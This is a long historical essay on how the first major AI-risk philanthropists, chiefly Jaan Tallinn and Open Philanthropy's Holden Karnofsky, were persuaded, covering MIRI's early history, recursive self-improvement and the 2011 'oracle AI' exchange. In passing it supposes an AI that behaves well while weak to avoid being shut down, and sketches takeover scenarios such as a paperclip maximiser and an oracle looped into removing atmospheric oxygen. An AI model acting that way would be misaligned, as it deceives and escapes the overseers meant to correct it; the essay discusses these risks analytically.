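# How the first major AI risk philanthropists were persuaded

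## Who were the first large funders, and what were they asked to believe?

AI risk here means the risk that AI systems more capable than humans cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines, and by the early 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were publishing on what such machines might do to us. Between 2009 and 2016, three private funders began to support work on the problem, which most AI researchers at the time ignored. Each could give far more than the field had been receiving. They were Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook.

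| Funder | Source of the fortune | Date of first gift | Size | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 | about 2009 | $5,000 | Singularity Institute |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX | 2015 | $10 million | Future of Life Institute |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded | 2015 | about $1.2 million | Future of Life Institute |

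The details of Tallinn's $5,000 gift come from a 2018 Popular Science profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* It places his first meeting with Yudkowsky about nine years earlier, so the date is approximate. By the time of the profile, he had given the Singularity Institute more than $600,000 and was donating to 11 organisations.

The last column shows that the three cases are not independent, because Tallinn, the earliest funder, had helped create the organisation that received the first gifts of the other two. That organisation was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark founded with Tallinn and others. Musk's $10 million paid for a programme of research grants there, and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Moskovitz and Tuna, then put money into the same programme.

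### What there was to fund

A donor who worried about AI in the 2000s had very few organisations to fund. Even in 2011, Tallinn counted only two to five research groups that took safety seriously. The oldest was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from a futurist mailing list, and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses were its first funders.

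The first large funders were paying for an attempt to build advanced AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's stated purpose on its tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are compatible with human survival and values, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out design features for such an AI. The Institute also began developing its own programming language, Flare, in 2001 and dropped it two years later.

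At some point the emphasis moved from building an AI to making sure that one would be safe. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, finds no clear date for the change. The tax forms suggest it was gradual. In 2007 the Institute added the aim of fostering a research community, and in 2010 it put the theory of safe self-improving AI first. But in February 2011 Institute staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year.

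Karnofsky's notes of that conversation give the best picture of the Institute's size just before larger donors took an interest. It spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, about $60,000, while several others worked for room, board and $1,500 a month. Staff were drafting papers for an academic conference, running a residential programme for visiting fellows and planning a panel of experts on topics such as nutrition. Asked whether they would do more with more money, they said they had no immediate plans for it. The Institute had also reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. Musk's later gift to the Future of Life Institute was about twenty times what the Singularity Institute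 spent in 2011.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, funded by a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, a wealthy writer on information technology. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's development office. In institute lore, the two men also sat next to each other at a dinner. Martin gave before Tallinn did, but calling him the first AI risk philanthropist would be a stretch, because he was endowing research on the future in general, and AI was one of several subjects that Bostrom's group studied.

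### The case in five claims

What did the Singularity Institute ask a donor to believe? Its own short statement from these years is Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The reasoning there runs together in places, but it comes apart into five claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
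2. It could arrive suddenly.
3. Its goals would not be humane by default.
4. Work done now can help.
5. This particular group can do that work.

The claim that superintelligence is possible is the most modest, because it includes no date. Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that nobody knew how to build even a human-level AI and that the field had underestimated the difficulty since the 1950s. But they argued that past failures do not show it can never be done, and that there is little reason to think the human brain is the upper limit on intelligence. Humans were the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, which is no evidence that they are the cleverest possible.

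The claim that AI's abilities would rise suddenly is stronger, and it rests on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and repeats. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easy improvements are found first, so the next one is harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is larger. If the first doubling of the AI's ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits inside two years. If every doubling takes a full year because the problems keep getting harder, ability still climbs steeply, but people have years to notice and respond.

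The Institute expected AI to advance suddenly, mainly because software seemed to be the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. This argument supports the prediction but doesn't prove it, and Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves called the rate hard to estimate. A donor can doubt that the advance will be sudden and still think AI dangerous. But if it is sudden, people need to prepare in advance, because nobody could correct mistakes along the way.

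The fear about goals was that an AI would be indifferent to humans, rather than hostile. An AI pursuing almost any aim will find uses for energy and raw materials, which humans also need. In Bostrom's well-known example, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. Such a system might also behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down. The claim was only that intelligence does not bring humane goals by default, and it allowed that someone could build an AI that had them. Making an AI system's objectives match what people actually want later became known as the value alignment problem.

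In arguing for an early start, Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, which seemed a reason to wait. They therefore favoured work whose benefits compound, such as the theory of programs that rewrite themselves while keeping the same goals, or better methods of forecasting. In a phone call and emails that they later published, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over whether it was too early for such work, and Karnofsky compared the Institute's efforts to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the probability of death from an AI disaster in double digits, and said that this gave him the outlook of a patient with a terminal disease, for whom an ill-timed search for a cure is still better than doing nothing.

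Funders also had to believe that the Institute's staff were the right people to pay. The Institute could point to its early papers, its fellows and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and it described itself as too small to do all the research needed. Someone who had never met the staff could assess an argument about self-improving software by reading it, but could not establish from the staff's own essays that they were the right people to do the work. Karnofsky looked for outside signs of ability, such as patents, technical publications or products that sold, and saw few. Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, had spent time with the staff and was willing to vouch for them.

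Karnofsky's writing from before either exchange shows that people did split the case in this way. In March 2010, in a comment under GiveWell's *A proposal for donors interested in causes/charities we haven’t covered*, he listed questions that any charity working on human extinction should answer. He thought the Institute had strong answers on what the risk was, whether this was the time to address it and who else was doing so. He had heard no satisfactory answers about its plan, its use of further money or the skills of its staff. Three months later, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called the risks from AI enormous but said the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. His view of early work seems to have hardened between that post and the exchange with Tallinn, so even one person could change which parts of the case he accepted within a year or so.

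Which claims a donor accepts affects where the money goes. A donor who doubts only the team will look for another recipient or found one. A donor who accepts the danger but sees no useful work to do yet will keep the money, however frightened they are.

### Argument, endorsement and trust

A funder can come to believe any of these claims in several ways. The simplest is to read the argument, test it and fail to refute it. A funder may also rely on endorsement, taking it as evidence that people whose expertise or standing he already respects have publicly agreed with the claim. Trust in an adviser or a community is broader, because the funder relies on their judgement in general. It can lead him to accept conclusions that he has never examined and that no recognised expert has endorsed.

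In practice, argument, expert endorsement and trust in an adviser mix, and people who explain themselves afterwards probably find it more comfortable to cite arguments than acquaintances. One rough way to separate the three is to ask what would have changed the funder's mind. Someone persuaded by the argument should have doubts if the reasoning is flawed, someone who relied on endorsement if the experts recant, and someone who relied on trust if the adviser shows poor judgement on other matters.

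In the February 2011 conversation, Karnofsky told the Institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views. He held back because the people best placed to judge the arguments mostly ignored them, and the famous people who spoke at the Summit rarely endorsed the Institute's mission. The staff replied that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found none, and was now a donor. Karnofsky had not known this, and said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. Within about two years of Tallinn's encounter with an argument, the Institute could present his experience to the next potential funder as social evidence.

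Karnofsky's position was also unusual because the money was not his. He and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. Its work with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, grew into Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy investigated causes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that the organisation had deliberately given a few key people, himself included, major weight in choosing causes and grants.

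The third case therefore involves two acts of persuasion. Somebody or something had to convince Karnofsky about AI, and he left an unusually full record of how that happened, much of it written while he still disagreed. Moskovitz and Tuna then had to be willing to give money based on his conclusion. They could have weighed the five claims themselves or decided to back Karnofsky's judgement, but his change of mind about AI is not evidence that they did either.

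## How did Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing persuade Jaan Tallinn?

Tallinn and Skype's other founders sold their shares to eBay in September 2005, two years after the launch, but he kept working at Skype and withdrew only gradually. Towards the end of the decade, while looking for something else to do, he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Yudkowsky. It opens with the origin of life, moves quickly through the printing press and the computer, and predicts that human civilisation will end within thirty years. According to Popular Science, the essay's mixture of computer code, quantum physics and quotations from Calvin and Hobbes hooked him, and he soon found that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 other articles and posts.

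Many of these were on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. They were in no helpful order and mixed in with other posts and long comment threads, so Tallinn wrote a program to make them readable. As he explained in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a 2026 podcast interview, the program collected everything by Yudkowsky and sorted it by date. Yudkowsky liked cryptic links, so the program labelled each one to help Tallinn decide whether to click it. It also cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn put the result on his iPhone and read it for most of a year.

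Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky. Accounts differ on whether he had finished the essays by then or had concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read. He introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". Soon afterwards he flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings, and he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a Panera Bread café in Millbrae. Tallinn recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's 2023 podcast *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that he tested the arguments and found no flaws. Yudkowsky remembers that Tallinn understood the details, which he says is very rare. Tallinn wrote the $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute after the meeting.

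The email is the only source for this story that dates from the time, and it shows the order of events. Tallinn had accepted that the danger was real and urgent before he met anyone from the Institute. He says he was convinced to do something about it himself only after the meeting. That fits the size of the cheque, which was tiny relative to his Skype fortune and looks more like an initial gesture of goodwill than a judgement that the Institute could use large sums.

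### When did it happen?

Tallinn has told the story many times, and the dates vary between tellings. In about 2015, he gave an early version to Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), a magazine article, gives a completely different origin.

| Account | What first drew him in | When he found it | When he met Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
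| Edge, about 2015 | Yudkowsky's writings | During a 2009 lawsuit over Skype | 2009 |
| Popular Science, 2018 | "Staring into the Singularity" | 2007 | About 2009 |
| Kahn, 2020 | Investing in the AI company DeepMind | No date | No mention |
| The Cognitive Revolution, 2023 | Yudkowsky's writings | End of his time at Skype | Spring 2009 |
| Manifold, 2026 | Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias | 2007 or 2008 | 2009 |

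The 2009 date for the meeting is fairly certain, since every account that dates it agrees. Kahn must have the order of events wrong, because DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought, did not exist until 2010, and Tallinn says he has known its co-founder Demis Hassabis since about 2011. Watching DeepMind from the inside may still have made him more worried. In an earlier interview with the same podcast, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2020), he remembered enjoying the discussions there while feeling that every new invention reduced the time left by years.

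The lawsuit is harder to fit into this chronology. Skype's founders fell out with the investors who were buying the company from eBay, and filed their American suit in September 2009. By then Tallinn had already spent most of a year reading and had attended the spring meeting. Perhaps he was still reading Yudkowsky that autumn, when the dispute kept him away from his desk at Skype, and later conflated the two periods. Tallinn is also unsure whether he discovered Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008. Starting in 2008 would fit a year of reading before the meeting, while starting in 2007 would leave some months unaccounted for, though nothing rules it out.

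Tallinn could easily have gone from the essay to the blog, though they would have affected him differently. Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, as a teenager who wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. He later disowned the essay and began warning about superintelligence. In 2018, Tallinn said the main idea that had persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, which he had read about on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky published his fullest posts on the subject there between June and December 2008. So the essay may have caught Tallinn's attention in 2007, but the argument that convinced him probably reached him a year or more later.

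### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the loop that drives an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price told the Templeton World Charity Foundation in an interview that the two men used to talk about the future of thinking machines on their evenings off.

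Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than any human could, and its successor could do the same. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Somebody had put the economic value of John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion, and Good jokingly valued his machine at a million Keyneses. He added that he was unsure whether the number should be positive or negative.

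But Good started from a machine that already surpassed people at everything. Yudkowsky tried to explain how a less capable AI might reach that point by itself, and why the process would differ from ordinary technical progress. He thought of intelligence as the power to steer the world towards outcomes that would almost never come about by chance. Natural selection has a little of this power, and over a very long time it produced brains, which have far more. People then used their brains to invent writing, science and computers, and each invention made further inventions easier. Yet none of these inventions redesigned the brain. A physicist in 2008 had much better instruments than Isaac Newton but the same kind of brain. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not be limited by a fixed design in this way, because it could use anything it learned about how to think well to improve the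 program that did the thinking.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 100, in arbitrary units, and its first redesign adds 10. Let *k* be the ratio of each gain to the one before it.

| *k* | Ability after 10 redesigns | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 165 | 188 | 199 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
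| 1.1 | 259 | 673 | 11,739 |

When *k* is 0.9, the gains shrink and their total stays below 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the AI never quite doubles its original ability. When *k* is 1.1, fifty redesigns multiply its ability more than a hundredfold. The table shows growth by number of redesigns, and each redesign might take a year or an hour. If a cleverer AI also works faster, the growth in the bottom row would be even more sudden.

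Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom sets off fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies away, and if it sets off more than one, the reaction grows. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to surpass human ability quickly, because slow, manageable improvement would require *k* to stay very close to 1, and he saw no reason why it should. However, *k* doesn't have to be constant. An AI might start with *k* at 1.1, use up the easy improvements and drop to 0.9. Its ability would then level off, and people would be in danger only if that level were high enough.

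Tallinn later explained in his own terms, in the 2020 Manifold interview, how speed leads to danger. Every chief executive knows that delegating gets more done but gives up some control, and he said humanity is in the same position with AI. Once humanity delegates the development of AI itself, he said, the smartest systems will no longer be ones that humans develop or control.

### Hanson's objection

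Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky, and the two debated on their shared blog through November and December 2008. One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would make his team better at building tools, a kind of recursive self-improvement carried out by people. The tools were excellent, but other people copied them, and Engelbart's laboratory never came close to outgrowing everyone else.

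Hanson thought innovation normally happens this way, mostly through many small improvements by many people who trade with and imitate one another. In his view, to overtake the world, a single AI in one laboratory would have to improve itself faster than everyone else combined, without its discoveries leaking out. He thought AI could speed up growth enormously. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that kind could cut the doubling time to weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up, with no single machine in charge. He also distrusted arguments that rested on new concepts nobody had tested against data, such as Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence as steering power.

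Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. Better ways of editing and sharing documents sped up only a small part of research, and the same human brains still did the hard thinking. He also thought we could learn little from economic history, because all of it comes from one species with one brain design. That design last changed substantially after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and a few million years of evolution were enough to produce a species that took over the planet. He saw no sign of diminishing returns in that change, and chimpanzees did not share in the gains through trade.

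Neither man could measure *k*. Yudkowsky was right that growth figures recorded while brains stayed the same are weak evidence about a world where they change.

But his comparison with chimpanzees is a single case, and it shows natural selection improving brains, which is different from a mind improving itself. Hanson's point about leakage also still holds after the reply. Even if *k* is above 1, one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world only if it can keep what it learns to itself.

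Tallinn's reading program included Yudkowsky's posts but not Hanson's, so Tallinn would have met objections to Yudkowsky's arguments mainly through links and Yudkowsky's replies. In the 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn mentioned Hanson only as the blog's co-author.

Even so, Tallinn's view has moved some way towards Hanson's. In Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019), he borrowed an idea from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and described researchers and their AI tools as one system that improves AI. He said the system would probably need a few more conceptual breakthroughs, and it was not obvious that humans would be the ones to make them. By 2026 he was asking listeners to imagine an AI company that replaces all its staff with AI, including the chief executive, and continues to develop AI without any people. He still considers a sudden laboratory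 accident one way things could go wrong, but he has admitted that he misses having just one fairly crisp idea of the danger.

### Reading like a programmer

Tallinn describes his way of judging arguments as debugging. If he cannot find a bug, he gives the conclusion some probability. He says years of programming taught him what it means for a thought to be fully specified, so he can ask whether someone is describing something a machine could in principle carry out or using metaphors to conflate different things. He told Edge that he agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that computers keep philosophy honest. A philosopher who can point to a program and say "this is what I mean" no longer depends on the listener's intuitions, which vary between cultures.

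An author's credentials hardly matter to someone who works like this, because a program can crash no matter who wrote it. That helped Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had little standing among AI researchers. Tallinn has cheerfully called the Institute's people weird, but says his training helped him evaluate their arguments.

The blog format helps explain why Yudkowsky's writing could persuade Tallinn. The posts were free and online, so Tallinn could download them all and rearrange them as he liked. They built on one another, so a reader who took them in order could trace a doubtful conclusion back to the assumption behind it. A lecture or a single paper would have given him much less to examine.

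The length of Yudkowsky's writing probably also mattered because, over a year of reading, Tallinn saw him reason about dozens of subjects, including some that Tallinn knew well. One long series from 2008 deals with quantum mechanics, and Tallinn had studied physics at university. Readers naturally give an author some credit on other subjects when he does well on ones they know. So Tallinn may have come to trust Yudkowsky's judgement as well as forming a belief about AI, although that trust came from the text rather than from the word of a university or a friend. He now relies on trust more openly. In 2026 he said that he mostly defers to other people in the AI safety community on when advanced AI will arrive, and that he had never seen Yudkowsky be completely off base.

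Debugging works less well on arguments about the future than on software. Tallinn says programming made him humble, because code he was sure was right would fail when he ran it, then fail again after he fixed the obvious mistake. A programmer who reads through his code and finds nothing wrong has learned rather little until he runs it, and in 2009 Tallinn had no equivalent way to test the argument about superintelligence. Cutting off the comment threads weakened his search for errors a little more, since a critic could drop out of view because Yudkowsky had lost interest in answering. Tallinn partly made up for this by spending days asking around the Bay Area for a rebuttal.

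Tallinn found no flaw in Yudkowsky's argument, but that alone would not have made AI risk his life's work. He told Edge that he is a convinced consequentialist, meaning he judges actions by their results, and that he looked for the area where he could make the most difference. Inequality and global warming were clearly important, but he did not think he could change much there. Hardly anyone was working on the risk of human extinction, and he had something besides money that the few people who were lacked.

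### Lending a reputation

The arguments lacked the backing of a name that outsiders respected. Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute money, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought it was more important that he had put the arguments into his own words and presented them to people who wanted to see some brand behind the speaker. When he spoke at the Institute's annual conference in 2012, the moderator introduced him by citing his work on Kazaa, a file-sharing program that had reportedly carried more than half of all internet traffic, and Skype, whose users had talked for 115 billion minutes in the second quarter of that year, according to the transcript of Tallinn's *Why Now?* (2012). Audiences could see from this record that he built things that work, though it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

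Tallinn adapted the case to his listeners by asking whether they had children and whether they could program. When parents suggested that humanity might not deserve to survive, he could point out that humanity included their children. With programmers, he could discuss AI directly, as a computer program. With everyone else, he used metaphors, such as comparing humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species.

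The clearest record of this approach at work is *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay by Huw Price (2013), who experienced it himself. Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, a few months after Tallinn had argued the case with Karnofsky. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer, and that he spent much of his time trying to improve the odds. Price wrote that he already knew of the intelligence explosion, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, and certainly nobody with such a practical record in software.

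This is a nearly pure case of endorsement, since Price already knew the argument and only the person making it had changed. Still, Tallinn's standing seems to have led Price to consider the argument without settling it for him. Price worked out his own case, which makes little use of runaway self-improvement. He reasoned that human intelligence, which gives people control of their surroundings, is the product of biological accidents and limits. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on a modest number of calories, for example. He thought that technology may soon produce machines free of those limits, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the change reasonably well. He challenged anyone who thought machines could never get that far to say what level they could reach, perhaps that of a fish or an early mammal, and then to say what biology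 did next that no machine could do.

He never became as worried as Tallinn. In 2013 he had not yet seen a strong case for the pessimism he had heard in the taxi, and noted that Tallinn was not always that gloomy. Some years later, in the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview, he guessed that the existential risk from AI this century was between zero and 10 per cent, adding that he was a philosopher and took most of his estimate from people who knew more.

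Price was about to take up a chair in philosophy at Cambridge. He already knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who had been warning about dangerous technologies for years, and he introduced him to Tallinn. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand because Skype, which he had helped build, kept them in touch with distant grandchildren. In 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tallinn contributed nearly $200,000 at the start.

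The Cambridge centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Tallinn told Popular Science that he considered these "gateway drugs". People who would dismiss a talk on superintelligence might come for the climate research, and he hoped they would stay because of the danger from AI. A professor of philosophy and a former president of the Royal Society now supported work on AI risk, a subject that a newcomer would have encountered mainly on blogs a few years earlier.

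Tallinn had less persuading to do at the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found in 2014. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads it, was already "very primed" for the arguments, as Tallinn put it. Tallinn supplied backing and connections. He had for some time been introducing the scattered groups that worked on such risks to one another, and he now had a second organisation near a famous university.

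Tallinn's reputation helped him much less with the rich. Soon after he took up the cause, he took Peter Thiel, who was already donating to the Singularity Institute, a list of ways he might use his time and reputation. Recruiting wealthy donors was near the top. Tallinn recalls Thiel telling him there was no point in talking to them. Tallinn tried anyway, and by 2020 he estimated that he had spoken to about a thousand billionaires, with very little success. He said Musk and Moskovitz had become interested "completely independently of me".

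## Why did the same case fail with GiveWell in 2011 and 2012?

Tallinn's best-documented attempt to persuade someone was with Karnofsky, and it failed. Karnofsky had known the arguments for about as long as Tallinn had. In 2007 he met Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who both later worked at the Singularity Institute. They told him about Yudkowsky's views and pointed him to a short essay in which Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should concentrate on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Tallinn wrote his first cheque two years later, but Karnofsky still did not want to fund the Institute.

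In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he remembered finding the subject fascinating and fun to discuss. He enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked how the people around it tried to explain exactly why they believed things. He suspected that liking them was a weakness, because they talked the way he did but had accomplished little that he could see, and he wanted to become more like people who had accomplished a lot.

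### What Karnofsky accepted

Karnofsky granted two of the Institute's five claims from the start. He agreed that superhuman AI was possible in principle and saw no particular reason to assume its goals would match human values. He always doubted the staff, partly because they seemed to think they might build such an AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. His views on the other two claims hardened over time.

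| Claim | 2007 to early 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is possible | Accepted | Accepted |
| It could arrive suddenly | No clear position | Thought it unlikely |
| Its goals would not be humane by default | Accepted | Accepted for AI that acts by itself, but expected AI that only reports |
| Work done now can help | Thought it was time to start, but doubted the Institute's plan | Thought the Institute's work probably irrelevant, and harmful if it had any effect |
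| This group can do that work | Rejected | Rejected |

The middle column relies partly on his memory, but notes from the time match it. In February 2011, Karnofsky told the Institute's staff that AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, and that a Friendly AI would be enormously beneficial if somebody could build it first. His intuition was that the Institute's work would not help with that. He added that his intuitions hardly mattered, because he knew so little about AI research.

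Karnofsky gave more weight to the silence of better-qualified people, which he took as a sign that strong counterarguments existed, even if he couldn't name them. When he tried the community's arguments on friends, the usual reaction was that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". Tallinn had treated his failure to find a flaw as a reason to give the conclusion some weight. But Karnofsky thought that anyone's reasoning, including his own, was very unreliable until they had tried an idea in practice, seen what went wrong and adjusted it many times, so an argument that nobody could refute on the spot might still have a flaw that only experience would expose.

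Karnofsky's contacts in the community thought he was simply put off by ideas that sounded absurd. He later conceded that this may have been a factor, perhaps a major one, though he had watched for it in himself.

He began to look more closely at the Institute in 2011. GiveWell was planning a new project, GiveWell Labs, that would consider any kind of giving, including work with no proven record. Donors were also asking him more often what he thought of the Institute.

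### A bomb that nobody understands

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone on 10 May 2011, about three months after the staff had mentioned him. Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. Tallinn's candor weakened his endorsement of the Institute. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn said he knew little about the Institute's research and that its main contribution had been to point out the problem. He also thought it had enough money for what it was doing. He wanted it to develop practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly.

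Tallinn did cite one endorsement from inside the field. He quoted Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on general-purpose AI, telling other developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit he was right. Karnofsky didn't discuss the endorsement and moved on to whether the work was premature.

Tallinn gave double-digit probabilities to both a runaway AI this century and death from an AI disaster. Karnofsky asked whether the Institute should prove its ability by selling something useful along the way, such as translation software. Tallinn returned to his comparison with a terminal disease, replying that this was like demanding that the cure have a second use. The staff had answered differently in February, saying that publishing general insights about AI might help someone else build a dangerous one first.

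When Tallinn compared their situation to trying to defuse a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they imagined. The steps they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that his best guess was that they wouldn't apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb. But if nobody present knew anything about bombs and a bomb squad might be on its way, he thought they should probably work on something else.

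Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, given what humans had done to the planet in 100,000 years, and that anyone who said the Institute's work could not be useful now had to prove it. His reply addresses doubts about whether AI is dangerous better than it addresses Amodei's objections. A patient with a terminal disease has a diagnosis and little to lose from an experimental treatment, but Amodei was questioning the diagnosis and warning that the Institute's work might cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

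### An AI like Google Maps

Karnofsky asked on the phone why an advanced AI would need to act. If a computer could predict the result of each possible action, its makers could have it report those predictions and do nothing else. Tallinn worried that even calculating the predictions might be dangerous, because a powerful enough program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to get them right. They continued discussing this question by email until 24 June.

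Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the program compares routes and shows the best one. The driver can ask for another route or ignore the advice, and the program doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky imagined an AI that did this for any goal. The user would say what they wanted, and the program would predict the result of each possible action, then display the best action and its likely consequences. He pointed out that once people had programmed the procedure for arithmetic, computers overtook them at it practically overnight, without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, an AI that only reported its predictions could arrive just as suddenly.

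Tallinn admitted that he had never considered this. A day later he replied that such a system, which he called a limited oracle, left three possibilities:

1. The AI cannot predict what changes to its own program would do. It is then no more powerful than its makers, and nothing runs away.
2. It can predict this better than its makers can, and it makes the changes. This is the familiar intelligence explosion.
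3. It could improve itself but doesn't. It stays safe only until somebody connects it to a simple program that keeps asking for the best action and carries it out.

To illustrate the third possibility, he imagined a program that kept asking the oracle what to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the AI would be enormously dangerous, but he was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world. He thought research on Friendly AI wouldn't help much with that, since a greedy or malicious user would ignore it. Tallinn conceded that the research probably wouldn't help once such an AI existed, but thought it could make a Friendly AI more likely to come first.

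Tallinn also thought the second possibility was more likely than the third, because programmers would naturally use early versions of an AI to help write later ones. Karnofsky doubted that a program could raise its general intelligence by itself. He argued that a chess program can test changes by playing millions of games, but a program trying to get better at predicting the real world would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise on. He added that evolution had refined how humans predict things through millions of years of trial and error, and even a superhuman AI might struggle to improve on that. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with poor materials and selected for the survival of genes, so it had probably left plenty to improve.

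Karnofsky supported his view with the history of chess programs. As he understood it, they had beaten humans because people wrote good algorithms, not because the programs taught themselves. That evidence no longer holds, because DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone in 2017. But his main point was about the real world, which has no complete set of rules to practise with, so chess doesn't settle whether he was right.

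### Where the two stopped

On 22 June, Tallinn listed four things Karnofsky would have to show for the Google Maps AI to count against the Institute's work: that it was overwhelmingly likely to be the first general AI, that nobody could use it to make a different kind, that its predictions would have no side effects, and that nothing in the Institute's research could apply to it. Two days later he summarised Karnofsky's position as more than 99 per cent confidence that the first three were all true. Tallinn himself gave that combination less than 10 per cent because it required so many conditions to be true at once, and probably less than 1 per cent once he considered the other evidence.

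The arithmetic behind his complaint is correct. If each of three conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 73 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure that all three hold, one would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each.

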